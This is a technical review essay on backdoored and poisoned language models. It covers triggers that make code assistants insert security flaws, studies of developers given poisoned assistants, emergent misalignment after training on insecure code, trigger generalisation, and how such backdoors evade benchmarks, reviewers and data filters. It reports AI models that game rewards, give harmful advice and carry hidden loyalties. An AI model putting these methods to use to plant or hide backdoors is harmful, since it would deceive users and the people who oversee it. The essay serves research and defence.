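The command test used by Hu and colleagues is too small to measure a difference of a few points reliably. If the scores of 67.2% and 64.6% came from separate sets of 300 requests, the 95% range for the difference would run from about −5 to +10 points. They used the same requests for every model, which narrows the range, but the published averages aren't enough to calculate by how much. With separate sets, estimating the difference to within two points would take roughly 4,400 requests per model.

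The exact-command score of 11.9% also has a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points, so the poisoned agents could have lost a quarter of their correct commands without a clear drop in the score. Scores on WinoGrande, one of the five pretraining tests, couldn't fall much because the unpoisoned model was already close to guessing.

Those five tests contain thousands of questions in total, so sampling error matters less there. But Hu and colleagues trained only one unpoisoned model of each size, so nobody can tell how much its score would have changed if they had trained it again.

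An average score can hide both losses and gains on individual tests. A change of ten points on one test out of four moves the mean by only 2.5 points, so Hughes and colleagues could find a steady average and a large shift on TruthfulQA in the same models. Mistral-7B, one of the models that Sun and colleagues poisoned, lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 2.0 on HellaSwag but gained 2.6 on ARC-Challenge, so its plain average fell by only 0.3. Sun and colleagues avoided this cancellation by averaging the sizes of the changes, regardless of direction.

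Hughes and colleagues trained models to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Two of these models also complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent. The four benchmarks contain no harmful requests, so their average does not measure this behaviour.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage that would show in written answers, because the model usually doesn't write one. Instead, the software compares the probabilities the model gives to the options and marks the item correct if the right option has the highest. If the probabilities for four options change from 45, 25, 20 and 10% to 30, 28, 22 and 20%, with the right answer first both times, the mark stays the same although the model has become much less sure. In a written answer, small errors accumulate. If the chance of going off course at each token rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the share of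 500-token answers that go wrong rises from 5% to 39%. Arcadia Alignment found a problem of this general kind in several of the altered models it examined, which kept good general-knowledge scores but followed instructions less well.

Two studies tested written text directly. Zhang and Pei used MT-Bench, in which another language model grades answers to open questions. Their three agents each scored 0.07 points lower out of 10, a drop they describe as less than 1%. Any one of these drops could be chance, as the standard deviation between runs was 0.03 to 0.06. Together, the three drops are about three standard errors from zero, so the loss is probably real, though too small for a user to notice. Zhang and Pei compared the agents with the original models, so the fine-tuning alone may have caused the loss, regardless of the backdoor.

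Their agents also scored well despite false triggers. When the trigger was a single word, up to 1.2% of ordinary requests set off the attack. At that highest rate, the 3/p rule gives a tester a 95% chance of seeing a false trigger in about 250 ordinary requests, but only if the tester inspects the agent's tool calls. MT-Bench would miss it because it grades only what the agent writes to the user.

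Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician when the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of suitable conversations. To measure clean behaviour without grading, Lamerton and Roger compared the trained model's probabilities with the original's, token by token, on ordinary chats. Their measure is the average of ln(P/Q), weighted by P, where P is the probability the original gives a possible next token and Q is the probability the trained model gives it. It stayed below 0.006, so the trained model gave the original's likely tokens at most about 0.6% less probability on average.

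The two models' probabilities are very close, partly because the training penalised this same difference on chats from the same collection. But a difference of 0.0043 per token, the figure for the middle of the three model sizes, would add up to a likelihood ratio of about eight or nine over a 500-token reply, if the rate held for text that the original model wrote. Someone with both models' probabilities could often tell which model had written a long reply, though a person just reading it almost certainly couldn't.

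None of the poisoned models in the table had insecure code as its payload. The model with the best evidence of unchanged scores had to learn a single fixed command, and its largest version had only 4 billion weights. Hu and colleagues also left out the phase of training on high-quality data that many developers now add after pretraining. Memorising one command need not interfere with much else, but learning to write a suitable flaw into each new program uses the skills that coding benchmarks measure, so it may be harder to do without lowering scores. Nobody has yet compared the two payloads in otherwise identical models.

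## Do tests and reviewers notice insecure code?

Insecure code usually does what the user asked, so it can pass a functional test, which checks only that a program works. Many security flaws show up only when someone supplies hostile input or looks at what information the program exposes.

### Two programs that pass the same test

Encryption provides a textbook example. AES, a standard cipher, works on blocks of 16 bytes, so a programmer who wants to encrypt a longer message has to choose a mode, which is a rule for handling several blocks. The outdated ECB mode encrypts each block separately. CBC mode first combines each block with the previous encrypted block. Write P_i for block i of the message, C_i for its encrypted form, E for encryption with the secret key, and ⊕ for the bit-by-bit operation that combines two blocks:

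ECB: C_i = E(P_i)

CBC: C_i = E(P_i ⊕ C_{i−1}), where C_0 is a fresh random block

A functional test encrypts a message, decrypts the result and checks that it matches the original. ECB and CBC both pass for every message. A security test might encrypt a message made of two identical blocks and compare the encrypted blocks. With ECB they are always identical, so an eavesdropper can see that the message repeats. With CBC they match with a probability of only about 1 in 2^128.

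A security test covers only the flaws its author thought of, and a program that uses CBC can still be insecure. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020), the first demonstration that an attacker could poison a code-completion model, used several open-source programs as case studies. A reviewer of the paper noticed that two of them already misused AES. One used CBC but didn't check encrypted messages before decrypting them, and the other used the same starting block every time.

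Models write insecure code even without poisoning. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has 450 programming tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. Agents are told only to write working software, and they never see the two sets of tests. One set checks that the program works, and the other attacks it while it runs. Six leading agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but passed both sets on only 16.4% to 25.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol passed the functional tests on 89.1% of tasks and both sets on 24.7%, so about 72% of its working programs were vulnerable.

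More functional testing doesn't necessarily reveal insecure code. In one of these tasks, the model Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports files. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug with corrupt archives. The program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read uploaded files with a parser that lets a file create arbitrary program objects.

These rates don't apply to everyday programming, because Wu and colleagues started from places where real developers had made mistakes and, among the public cases, favoured difficult ones. The gap is much smaller in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), where Anthropic's Claude Code agent attempted 48 tasks five times each. The code worked in 94.2% of attempts and was both working and secure in 86.7%, so about 8% of the working programs were insecure. For six tasks, the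 results were insecure in all five attempts.

An attacker's flaw may therefore be mixed in with many accidental ones. A customer who finds it has good reason to fix the program but little reason to suspect that someone tampered with the model.

### Poisoned code models since 2020

Schuster and colleagues attacked two models that suggest code completions as a developer types. One was based on GPT-2, an early language model, and the other on Pythia, an older design that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. They wanted the models to suggest three insecure choices: ECB mode, an obsolete version of the SSL protocol for secure connections, and too few rounds of computation when turning a password into an encryption key.

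Fine-tuning on poisoned files raised the probability that the model gave to the insecure choice, among the possible completions, from 0–20% to 30–100% in almost all cases. In one program, the GPT-2 model gave CBC 91.7% and ECB 3.8% before the attack, and gave ECB nearly 100% afterward. The clearest failure was an attempt to make Pythia suggest ECB in every file, which raised the probability of ECB to only 0.4%.

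The attack also worked on GPT-2 when the only change was adding files to its training data. The obsolete SSL version became the first suggestion in 90.5% of test files, up from 2.2%. The accuracy benchmark measured how often one of the model's top five suggestions matched what the original developer had written. The clean model scored 92.7%, and the models with poisoned training data scored 92.6% to 92.9%. Choices of encryption mode or protocol version are too rare in ordinary code to noticeably change this average.

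Later attacks target larger models that write whole functions. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) report that a poisoned model with 32 billion weights wrote code with a chosen type of vulnerability in up to 95% of triggered cases, while its scores on two benchmarks that test whether code works fell by less than 6%.

Some attackers may not need access to the training files. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that works through the feedback users give on a model's answers. The researchers used it to favour code that doesn't check the identity of the server it connects to. When the model had to choose between a secure and an insecure version, it chose the insecure one 53% of the time, while its score on a short general-knowledge test stayed at about 70%. Since 53% is close to chance, the attack seems to have removed the model's preference for secure code without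 creating a strong preference for insecure code.

A July 2026 test gives the clearest separation between triggered and ordinary behaviour. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used LoRA adapters to backdoor five openly available models with 8 to 117 billion weights. The models were supposed to repair security bugs and, when the code came from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), also insert a harmless line that writes a message to the system log. Each model inserted the line on all 613 kernel prompts and on none of the 328 others, and every repair was correct. The unmodified models never inserted the line.

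Zero false triggers out of 328 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. The 463 prompts about kernel code kept out of training came from only four files, so they are limited evidence that the models recognise the kernel in general. AISLE, which published the test, sells security products and did not report standard benchmarks. Mada argues that a reviewer who checks only whether the bug is gone would approve these patches, but the test included no reviewers. The extra line is unrelated to the repair, so a careful reviewer might well question it.

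### Developers with a poisoned assistant

For *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested 30 professional developers from three companies, 12 of whom worked mainly in security. Ten used a chat-style tool that wrote code from a description, ten used a tool that completed lines as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. Both tools ran on a poisoned model with about 6 billion weights, and the participants did not know it was poisoned.

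Everyone had to encrypt social security numbers, look up students in a database, and find the internet address for a domain name by running a system command. For the first task, the poisoned model suggested a fixed encryption key and ECB mode. For the other two, it suggested code that would let an outsider insert database instructions (SQL injection) and system commands (command injection), respectively.

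The table gives the number of developers, out of ten unless stated otherwise, whose finished program had each flaw. The number who took the flaw from the poisoned suggestion is in brackets.

| Flaw | Chat-style tool | Completion tool | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 (9) | 8 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| ECB mode | 8 (8) | 3 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 (9) | 8 (3) | 9 |
| Command injection | 7 (7) | 5 (3) | 2 |

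Between 70% and 90% of the chat-style group accepted each poisoned suggestion, compared with 30% to 40% of the completion group. All the programs passed the functional tests except one encryption program, written by a developer who had no AI tool.

Acceptance rates overstate the harm in the database task, where nine of the ten developers without an AI tool wrote the same flaw. The encryption task gives better evidence that the poisoned chat-style tool made code less secure. If the tool had no effect, gaps as large as those for the fixed key and ECB would arise by chance about 1% and 0.5% of the time, respectively. For command injection, the figure is about 7%, so we can't be confident of an effect with only ten people per group.

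Security specialists were no better than other developers at noticing the insecure code. Among the developers with an AI tool, none of the eight security specialists used a secure key, while two of the twelve others did. Oh and colleagues found no significant correlation between years of experience and the attack's success. When interviewed afterwards, most of the specialists knew about the general problems but said they had concentrated on making the program work in the time they had.

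The three people in the chat-style group who rejected some suggestions were more cautious about the tool. One noticed that its first answer narrowed her ideas, so she decided to think through the last task before opening the tool. Another looked for security problems and rewrote the database query. The third doubted that the suggested code would work and said he would have used it if he had known the tool was reliable.

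Developers with the completion tool usually began with a web search and often copied a secure example, so the poisoned model had less chance to influence them. One of them started with CBC, ran into an unrelated error, and accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB while fixing it. Most developers without an AI tool avoided command injection only because the function they used is safe by default.

Even the experimenters may have misjudged what was secure. They present one participant's command program as an example of secure code because it rejects domain names containing either of two special characters. But the program still passes the name to a command shell, and many shells also treat a semicolon as the start of a new command.

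The tasks were unrelated to the participants' own jobs, and people may take more care with code they will have to maintain. But later studies also found that developers trust insecure suggestions. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave freelancers an assistant that suggested an outdated way of storing passwords, and the freelancers had high trust in its code. Explicit security instructions and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code, according to a summary of the study in *From Preventive to Reactive* by Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026). Bappy and colleagues also watched professionals use an unpoisoned assistant. None of the professionals mentioned security in their first prompt, although some had just described the relevant danger in an interview.

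### Automated reviewers

A company can have a second model review every code change, and these reviewers seem to have improved quickly. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that GitHub's tool often missed serious flaws, including SQL injection, and commented mainly on style and typos.

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models on 265 code changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities into Firefox, OpenSSL and seven other large projects. The projects had accepted all of these changes. A model got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw. The best model found 78.1% of the flaws, the worst found 32.5%, and 23 flaws were missed by all eight. In 68% of the misses, the model raised a concern about a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. Logic errors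 were harder to find than memory-handling errors.

These flaws were accidental, but an attacker could choose ones that reviewers tend to miss. Textbook errors like using ECB mode are probably easier to catch than a subtle mistake spread over several files. The experiment didn't measure how often the models raise false alarms, which affects whether developers keep reading their reports.

Suppose a reviewer has a 78% chance of catching each planted flaw, independently of the others. If the assistant plants ten, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.78^10, or about 92%. The chance that all ten get through is less than one in a million. An attacker who needs only one flaw to get through will probably succeed, but the reviewer will probably find most of the others. If the ten are copies of the same flaw, independence is a poor assumption, because a reviewer who misses the first is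 likely to miss the rest.

### Security tests without the cue

Security tests can detect flaws that functional tests ignore, but they have gaps too. One common method, static analysis, uses software to search code for dangerous patterns without running it. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes a comparison in which CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, missed more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code. A program that does nothing can also pass a security test, so Wu and colleagues count a success only when the same program passes both the functional and security tests.

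A security benchmark made of clean prompts won't contain the trigger, though a test of code written during real work may. A poisoned model can even look safer than a clean one on clean prompts. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to suggest an obsolete SSL version only in files from a chosen project. In those files, it became the model's first suggestion in 69.6% of cases, up from 3.4%, while in other projects the rate fell from 3.0% to 0.8%. The attack was less precise when they could only add training data. The rate in other projects then rose from 3.7% to 25.0%, so a security test on unrelated code could have caught that version of the attack.

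A tester can find a conditional flaw this way only by guessing the cue or using a detector such as CodeScan, which examines the code a model writes. CrowdStrike guessed at cues when it tested DeepSeek-R1. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, some of them politically sensitive, and sent each prompt five times, which gives 250 answers per description. The rise from 19% to 27.2% for the Tibetan control system is about 2.2 standard errors if both rates come from 250 independent answers. If none of the 121 descriptions made a difference, chance alone would produce three or four gaps of that size.

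The overall pattern is harder to dismiss as chance. CrowdStrike found significant increases in insecure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government. A smaller model trained on R1's answers often showed stronger effects. In a follow-up, the firm asked R1 for a website with several of these cues in the prompt. The site had a working sign-up page and a panel for managing accounts, but anyone could open the panel without logging in. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, the sites always had severe flaws, while a site for football fans had milder ones.

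VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance", which suggests an intent that CrowdStrike did not find. CrowdStrike can't determine the cause. It suspects that political training gave the model negative associations with certain groups and that these affected its code, much as training on insecure code can lead to broader misconduct.

The size of the effect can't show whether it was intended. A rise of eight points is far weaker than the all-or-nothing behaviour in the AISLE test, but deliberate backdoors can also be weak, like the rare string in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained. Proof of intent would have to come from evidence other than the model's answers, such as poisoned training files or records of who chose them.

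## Does a narrow behaviour stay narrow?

Even if tests and reviewers miss a model's insecure code, the model's misaligned answers on other subjects (emergent misalignment) might reveal the problem. A backdoor trigger can also generalise, so that cues the attacker never used set off the hidden behaviour.

### What training on insecure code did

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't warn of them. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model suggested violence as a way to get quick cash, advised users to electrocute themselves, and called for the eradication of humanity. Dubiński and colleagues report that the misaligned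 models' accuracy on TruthfulQA was 47.4%, lower than the original model's.

Models fine-tuned on either of two control datasets did not become broadly misaligned. One dataset had secure answers to the same requests, and in the other, users asked for the insecure code for teaching purposes. So fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause broad misalignment, even when the code is insecure.

Dubiński and colleagues later repeated the teaching control with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when they wrapped the same questions in wording that resembled the training requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with that wording, so the wording alone didn't cause the change. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%. A stated good purpose may therefore have mostly prevented the misalignment from spreading in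 GPT-4o but hidden the spread in GPT-4.1.

The models that Betley and colleagues trained with a trigger were misaligned only when the trigger was present, but their misalignment then covered a broad range of behaviour.

### How far to trust the rates

Most studies of emergent misalignment have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100, once for coherence and once for alignment. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. Domingues and colleagues point out that the resulting rate of misalignment depends on the judge model, the thresholds and the questions, and that some studies use fewer than ten questions. The rate can also include answers that are harmful only through incompetence. For example, a model that has lost some medical knowledge may give dangerous advice without having become any more inclined to do harm.

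They propose a stricter definition. The fine-tuning must have caused the increase in misconduct, both the prompt and the harmful content must lie outside the training subject, and a loss of ability must not explain the increase. Their benchmark has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misconduct, and they used it to test eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misconduct, which is good evidence that the harmful answers cause the effect. But they trained each model only once on each dataset, so the differences between particular models are less certain.

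Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ a lot in what they did wrong. Earlier work that Domingues and colleagues cite found that training on insecure code led more to control-seeking and privacy violations, while training on bad advice led to directly harmful recommendations. A tester who checks only for dangerous advice could underestimate the effect of training on insecure code.

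Small features of the training data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely an artefact of differences in response length. Once the experimenters evened out the lengths, they could make the model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Misalignment does spread beyond the narrow behaviour in many setups, but the rate in one setup does not reliably predict the rate in another.

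### Why harm spreads

A harmful persona, or internal features shared by many kinds of harm, would explain why training on insecure code also affects a model's answers about money or boredom. Researchers later claimed that training models on different harmful subjects shifts their activations in a similar direction.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that training on insecure code erodes earlier safety training instead of creating something new. He compared the base Qwen2.5-Coder-32B model, the version trained to follow instructions, and that version after further training on insecure code. The instruction-trained model gave a very low probability to a harmful answer from the original study. The other two gave it much higher probabilities, which were similar to each other.

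He also looked at gradients, which show how training on an example would change the weights. The ordinary and educational datasets contained identical insecure answers, but the gradients differed depending on what the user had asked for. This fits the original controls, since the model was responding to the code's apparent purpose as well as its text.

Giordani describes the two sets of gradients as distinct and opposing, but they may look opposing only because he subtracted the mean before comparing them. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) point almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1. If his mean covered both datasets, any consistent difference between them would look like opposition. Erosion of safety training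 also can't fully explain the results for the model with a trigger, because that training still worked on inputs without the trigger.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied why a model doesn't learn to be harmful in only one subject. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, which produced more coherent harmful answers than insecure code did. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and her co-authors later found general misalignment much easier to reach than narrow misalignment, judged by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient, roughly, if it fits the training examples with a small change to the model. One such change may be enough to make a model give bad advice on every subject. Limiting the bad advice to medicine would take a second change that cancels the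 first on all other subjects, and training on medical questions alone doesn't reward that second change.

Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule, which sets the size of the training steps over time. They used one model and one dataset of risky financial advice. No schedule clearly improved behaviour on other subjects without worsening the fit to the training data. Broad misalignment usually grew as the fit improved, so a more thoroughly trained payload may also be more visible. This supports the idea that the general solution is easier to find, but other changes to the training might still produce a narrow one.

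An attacker can't assume that a payload will stay narrow just because its training examples look innocent. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on real answers to chemistry questions posted online. Even the most upvoted answers produced some broad misalignment, and the most downvoted produced more.

### Questions close to the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) treat the spread of harmful behaviour as ordinary generalisation that weakens with distance from the training prompts. Before any harmful training, they ran each model on the prompts it would be trained on and averaged the activations. They then measured how far 822 other prompts were from that average. After the training, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged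 −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance increased. The original models showed almost no such pattern.

That correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. The researchers averaged the harm scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation, and they reported the result from the model's best layer. The scores were also noisy, since the ratings from the model that judged the answers correlated at only about 0.6 with human ratings.

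Their experiments on format are more directly relevant to insecure code. They rewrote bad advice as small pieces of code with the same content, and insecure code as advice. Broad misalignment was much lower after training on code than after training on advice, and the average difference across models and datasets was 52.5%. Ordinary chat questions look more like requests for advice than like half-finished programs, so a code payload may show up less in conversation than bad medical advice would.

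They also question whether the same harmful direction explains every case. In the model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). When they removed the medical direction from the medical model, misaligned answers fell from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.28%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) did find some overlap in attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Three of the five most important head locations recurred in every misaligned model it tested, but heads in the same location can do different things in different models.

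Li, Dai and colleagues think the persona explanation fails as well. In models that were only told to act evil, distance and harm were barely correlated on average (−0.08, compared with −0.75 in the fine-tuned models). But results varied considerably between models. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 for the prompted model and −0.65 for the fine-tuned one, so this test couldn't distinguish them. I read this as evidence against a single persona that takes over everywhere, but not against one that appears only in some contexts.

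### Mixing in ordinary data

Dubiński and colleagues tested how much context affects the behaviour of models trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the same questions came with an instruction to fill in a code template and return the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. It was still 22.3% when only 20% of the training data was insecure code. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with template rates of 43.3% for the 90% mixture and 31.2% for the 20% mixture.

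The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the generic questions. But when the question about boredom on a road trip was changed to ask about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA matched the original model's, so the benchmark did not detect this conditional misalignment, although it had detected broad misalignment in other models.

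In these experiments, the harmful data had a strong effect by itself, and the ordinary data limited where the harm appeared. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a stranger case in *Homeopathic Learning*, where poisoned data had little effect until they added clean data.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on examples of reward hacking, where an assistant games the way a task is marked instead of doing it properly. The poisoned examples included an inoculation prompt, a technique that Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced as a safety measure. Developers openly request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt so that the model is less likely to learn to do it unasked. In this experiment, the prompt became the trigger. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt.

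After training only on poisoned examples, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the trigger prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples were poisoned, the rate was 15.7% under the trigger prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary prompt, about the same as before training. Every training set had 970 examples, so the mixed set contained only about 194 poisoned ones, yet it raised the rate under the trigger prompt far more than 970 poisoned examples alone.

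Clarke and colleagues report each run's results from the point in training where it misbehaved most under the trigger prompt. That inflates the 15.7% and the 6.7% in the same way, so it probably doesn't explain the rise. They did only three runs per mixture.

The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones. The rate under the trigger prompt was 9.7% when the researchers used general instructions as the clean examples and 6.0% when they used mathematical word problems, no higher than with the poisoned examples alone.

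Their other experiments show larger effects. In one, a model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but training on such lists can pass the trait to a second copy of the same model, an effect called subliminal learning. A second copy trained only on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy gave German answers to 72.0% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Training only on the lists for Michael for the same number of steps had no effect, and using twenty times as many of them produced German answers at most 4.0% of the time. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared.

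Similarly, adding clean training data made an image classifier mislabel a wider range of digits when they carried a white patch. Clarke and colleagues put the patch on training images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The patch then worked on those digits with or without clean data. The classifier mislabelled other patched digits 9.8% of the time without clean data, and 60.5% of the time when clean images of 0 to 4 were added. At most 0.3% of images without the patch were affected.

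### How clean examples shift the credit

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression that has two features, the task and the trigger. Every poisoned example contains both, so the model could fit the data by linking the unwanted trait to either one. Which one it links depends on regularisation, a penalty on changes to the model. They assume that the task is the much larger feature, because it covers the whole request and the format of the answer, while the trigger may be a single name. Linking the trait to the task therefore takes a smaller change to the model and incurs a smaller penalty.

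Write u for the credit given to the task and v for the credit given to the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples of the same task, their formula follows from making this sum as small as possible:

n_p(u + v − 1)² + (a + n_c)u² + c·v²

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, where the two credits should add up to 1. Clean examples contain the task but not the trait, so they penalise u. The constants a and c are the strength of the regularisation on each feature, expressed as a number of examples. The solution for the trigger is

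v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, v = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30) = 0.03. With 5,000 clean examples added, v = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.297) = 0.63.

| Clean examples added | Credit to the task (u) | Credit to the trigger (v) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
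| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

An ordinary chat question that mentions the trigger contains the second feature but not the first, so v is the share of the trait that appears in the answer. In the first row, the model has learned the trait but tied it to the task, so a chat question doesn't bring it out. When the training data includes clean examples, tying the trait to the task raises the loss, so training shifts the link from the task to the trigger.

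The formula also explains why unrelated clean data helps less. Unrelated data doesn't contain the task feature, so it doesn't constrain u. If n_p is small, the term c/n_p keeps v low however much clean data there is. In the German experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones.

Some of the results don't fit the regression. For a training set of 30,000 examples, these constants put the strongest effect at about 50% poisoned data, but the experiment found it at 30%. Without clean data, v can never exceed a/(a + c), or about 3%, yet another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from poisoned lists alone when trained on 50,000 or more. The type of optimiser also mattered, and the regression doesn't include one. Clarke and colleagues call the regression a simplified hypothesis. They tested two small language models, mostly with LoRA, and nobody has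 yet shown the effect in pretraining or with insecure code as the payload.

### Cues that nobody trained

Parts of a trigger can also set off the behaviour. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They used three triggers, then tested ten fragments of each on 50 harmful requests. The table gives average attack success rates.

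| Model | Trained triggers | Fragments | Range across fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 67% | 50% | 30–70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49% | 33% | 6–60% |

Many of the fragments worked nearly as well as the full trigger, and a few did slightly better, but each rate comes from only 50 requests and so has a margin of error of up to 14 points. The researchers conclude that a trigger's influence is "largely invariant to its specific surface form", which is too strong for results that range from 6% to 60%. In one case, moving a trigger from the start of the prompt to the end also cut its success rate on Llama from 66% to 18%.

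All the substitutes were pieces of the original trigger, so the test doesn't show that unrelated words would work. It also lacks a baseline for how often the backdoored models complied with no trigger. If that rate was 30%, the weakest fragments had no effect on Llama. Microsoft's researchers also found that incomplete triggers often work, which makes the general finding more credible.

A prompt worded like the training prompt can trigger the trained behaviour even if it means the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with an inoculation prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In seven of ten training runs, the model claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time without that prompt. With the prompt, it almost always made the claim. A prompt that told it never to adopt unexpected characters also produced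 the claim at a substantial rate, although results varied widely between runs.

A trigger may not appear in the training data. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, quotes a description of an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film. It inferred both the cue and the behaviour from what it had already learned about the films.

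A wider trigger gives an attacker more chances of success but also more false triggers, which make the backdoor easier to find by chance.

### When narrowness holds

A model learns a narrow trigger best from training data that also contains many similar examples without the trigger. The model that answered Michael in German used English for every other name the researchers tried. An attacker who plants web pages can rely on the developer's clean data for some of these examples, while one who sells a fine-tuning dataset has to include them. A filter that tests a suspicious batch by itself may therefore pass data that becomes harmful when combined with the rest of the training data.

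A narrow behaviour is most likely to spread visibly when all the fine-tuning data is harmful. Clarke and colleagues trained a model only on risky financial advice, and it became misaligned on every kind of prompt they tried. When the training data also included a trigger and general instruction data, the model misbehaved only when the trigger was present.

Keeping the payload itself narrow is much harder. In the insecure-code experiments, models given the right cue produced harmful answers about other subjects as well as bad code. A fixed command might stay narrower because it gives the model less to generalise from, but Hu and colleagues didn't test whether their poisoned agents also gave harmful advice when the trigger was present.

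A tester who can guess what kind of data the model was trained on has a large advantage. With the code template, GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time on average. If every answer had that chance of being misaligned, a tester would need about 11 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. With the standard questions, where the rate was below 0.4%, the tester would need more than 740.

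## Does later training remove it?

A developer who downloads a backdoored model will usually train it further, which might remove the backdoor even if nobody has found it. The outcome is hard to predict because the developer's data almost never contains the trigger, so training can change the model's response to the trigger only as a side effect of changing weights that the model also uses for ordinary inputs.

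### The missing training signal

Write θ for the model's weights. Supervised fine-tuning on clean examples (x, y) lowers the loss

L_clean(θ) = −average of ln p_θ(y | x)

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measure a backdoor's strength with a second loss. Here x_T is an input with the trigger in it and y* is the payload:

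L_backdoor(θ) = −average of ln p_θ(y* | x_T)

The lower this loss, the more reliably the trigger produces the payload. A developer who wanted to remove the backdoor would raise it, but L_clean contains no triggered inputs. One step of clean training changes the weights from θ to θ − η∇L_clean, where η is the learning rate (the step size) and ∇ stands for the gradient. To a first approximation,

L_backdoor after the step ≈ L_backdoor before the step − η ∇L_backdoor · ∇L_clean

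Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the clean and backdoor losses push the weights in similar directions, because the dot product of their gradients is then positive. It weakens the backdoor if they push in opposite directions, and has no effect on it if they depend on different weights, because the dot product is then zero.

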